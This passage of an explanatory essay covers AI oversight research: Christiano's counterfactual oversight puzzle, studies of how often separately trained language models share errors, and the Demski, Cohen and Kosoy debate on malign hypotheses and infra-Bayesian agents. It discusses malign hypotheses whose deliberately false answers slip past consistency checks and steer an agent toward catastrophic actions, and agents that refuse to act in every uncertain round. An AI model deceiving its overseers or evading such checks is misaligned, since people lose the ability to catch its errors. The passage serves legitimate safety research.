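Christiano had posed a cleaner version of the difficulty in 2016. Suppose a predictor answers 100,000 questions a day on behalf of a human, who has time to answer only one of them. A day goes well only if all 100,000 predictions are acceptable. Nobody can inspect the predictor's hypotheses, but its designers know two things about it:

- There is a good model, and on any day when the predictor's expected loss is within one bit of that model's, all its predictions are acceptable.
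- Over any sequence of answers it learns from, the predictor's total loss exceeds the good model's by at most ten bits.

The aim is to choose the human's one question each day to minimize the number of bad days, even if the predictor's errors are adversarial.

The simplest method is to pick a question at random. Christiano calls this counterfactual oversight, and Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes it as labeling a random subset of the data. On a bad day, the predictor loses at least one extra bit over 100,000 questions, so a random answer exposes as little as 1/100,000 of a bit on average. At that rate, the allowance of ten bits lasts a million bad days, or about 2,700 years.

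If the designers could see the hypotheses and asked each day about the question on which they disagree most, there would be at most 1,000 bad days, provided that good hypotheses held at least a thousandth of the weight. Christiano doubted that any method could do better than about 1,000 in the worst case, when many equally likely models each make one odd prediction.

Asking is useful when the good model would score much better than the predictor, but the designers don't have the good model. The predictor could instead forecast which questions it will answer badly, but a bad score can also mean that the human is unpredictable. If the human's answer depends on a coin toss, for instance, asking teaches the predictor nothing.

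In a harder version, questions lead to further questions. To count the prime numbers with 100 binary digits, the human might ask how many start with 10 and how many start with 11, then split each group again. One wrong count after many splits can make the final answer wrong. There is a possible question for every string of up to 100 digits, about 2.5 × 10³⁰ in all, so checking them at random has almost no chance of finding the error.

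### How often separately trained models err alike

Developers can already compare language models from different companies, but these models often make the same mistakes, which limits the diversity of their hypotheses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On the second, it was 60% compared with 33%.

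Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Even after allowing for that, more accurate models shared more errors. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, confirmed the trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions, so they subtracted the agreement expected by chance:

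similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy.

The danger for an agent that asks whenever its models disagree is that they may all give the same wrong answer. Correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to tell how often that happens, so Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, counted the questions that every model got wrong. All 67 models, from 21 providers, failed on 17 of 330 open-ended mathematics problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times as many as a standard statistical model predicts from the pairwise correlations.

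The format of the questions mattered. Among 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that every model got wrong, but all the models failed on ten of 79 science questions from the same test when they had to write their own answers. With only a few options, some model in a large group will often guess right. These counts include questions on which the models gave different wrong answers. That disagreement would have made a cautious agent ask, so the counts are upper limits on undetected errors.

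A test of legal knowledge illustrates the difference between majority voting and requiring unanimity. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%, so an agent that acted only when all fifteen agreed would have been wrong on at most 1.6%. It would have asked for help on at least 14% of questions, and probably many more, since one weak model's disagreement would be enough to make it ask.

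Choosing more varied models helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested pairs of fifteen open-weight models on true and false claims, and calculated how often both accept the same false one. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

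If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this only to 8.2%, while halving both error rates at the original correlation reduces it to 4.2%. The measured results were similar. With simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, while the rate of shared errors was 9.8% and 8.9%, respectively. With another type of classifier, the rate of shared errors was slightly higher for pairs from different families.

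*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the most diverse groups of five models gave the same wrong answer only slightly less often than other groups of similar ability, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some pairs may be much more independent. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the shortfalls of most models on 62 tasks had an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude's and Gemini's was only 0.12.

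Gorbett and colleagues also devised a check that does not require knowing the correct answers. They showed the models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models label both claims true, they must share an error. The check misses models that label the false claim true and the true claim false, because their answers are consistent. A malign hypothesis's deliberately false answers would presumably be consistent too, so the check would miss them.

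These measurements concern ordinary mistakes, so they can't show how often separately trained models would share a hidden goal. But they count against the independence that would let a small ensemble suffice. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, carry only about two votes' worth of independent information. If nine training runs were likewise worth only two independent runs, Demski's 10% chance that any one run is safe would give a 19% chance that at least one was safe, compared with 61% for nine independent runs.

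### When no hypothesis is true

A larger ensemble doesn't help if it lacks the true hypothesis. Demski conservatively guessed that an exact copy of his brain would be one of at least 10^100 possible hypotheses, so in practice an agent has only approximations of the truth. An approximation can be harmless and still be dropped from the ensemble through bad luck.

He later gave an example about imitating a woman called Sally. A benign hypothesis happens to predict her opinions about flowers well, and a malign one happens to predict her opinions about butter well. Then butter becomes important in Sally's life. Suppose the two hypotheses start with equal weight, and the benign one assigns only 50% probability to each of her choices about butter while the malign one predicts them with certainty. After fourteen choices, the benign hypothesis has about 1/16,000 of the malign one's weight, so a top-set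 agent with α = 0.0001 drops it.

Cohen replied that there should also be a benign hypothesis that includes knowledge of butter and a malign one that includes knowledge of flowers, so the relative weight of the two groups is still what matters. Demski found this a new way of looking at the problem and wasn't sure what to think. He saw no limit on how low the best benign hypothesis might rank without realizability.

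Kosoy's response is infra-Bayesianism, a theory in which each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Such a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. For example, "Sally buys butter on Mondays" is the set of all distributions in which she does, whatever happens on other days. It is true if the real process is anywhere in the set, so it doesn't have to describe Sally completely. In the 2021 discussion, Kosoy said such a hypothesis would model only the parts of reality that the agent has the computing power to model.

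The agent evaluates an action by its lowest expected value across all the distributions in the set. Suppose a drug has a value of 0.9 or 0.2, depending on something the hypothesis leaves open, while doing nothing has a value of 0.5. A Bayesian who considers both cases equally likely expects 0.55 from the drug and gives it. An infra-Bayesian agent values the drug at 0.2 and does nothing.

An agent like this might choose the null action forever if its set allows a disaster after every other action. Under the theory, the agent can partly avoid this by spreading its prior over many sets and averaging their worst-case values. If a hypothesis that guarantees the drug a value of 0.9 has 99% of the weight, and one that allows anything has 1%, the drug has a value of at least 0.891 and the agent gives it.

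However, averaging brings back the original problem, because a malign hypothesis can be a set that contains just one distribution. In Case A, the forty malign hypotheses have 98.8% of the weight, so if each assigns value only to the catastrophic action, the average favors that action just as strongly. The agent could instead take the lowest value across all surviving hypotheses, which would keep it safe in Case A. But in Case B it would refuse to act in every deviating round, as it would under the unanimity rule. If a mentor is available, an agent that would otherwise never act will keep asking instead.

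Infra-Bayesianism relaxes the requirement that one hypothesis be exactly true, but a designer still has to choose a threshold. Christiano was fairly uncertain whether it would work even for relaxing that requirement. Kosoy was more confident, though she said that some details remained to be worked out and that fully specifying the right prior would take researchers most of the way to artificial general intelligence.
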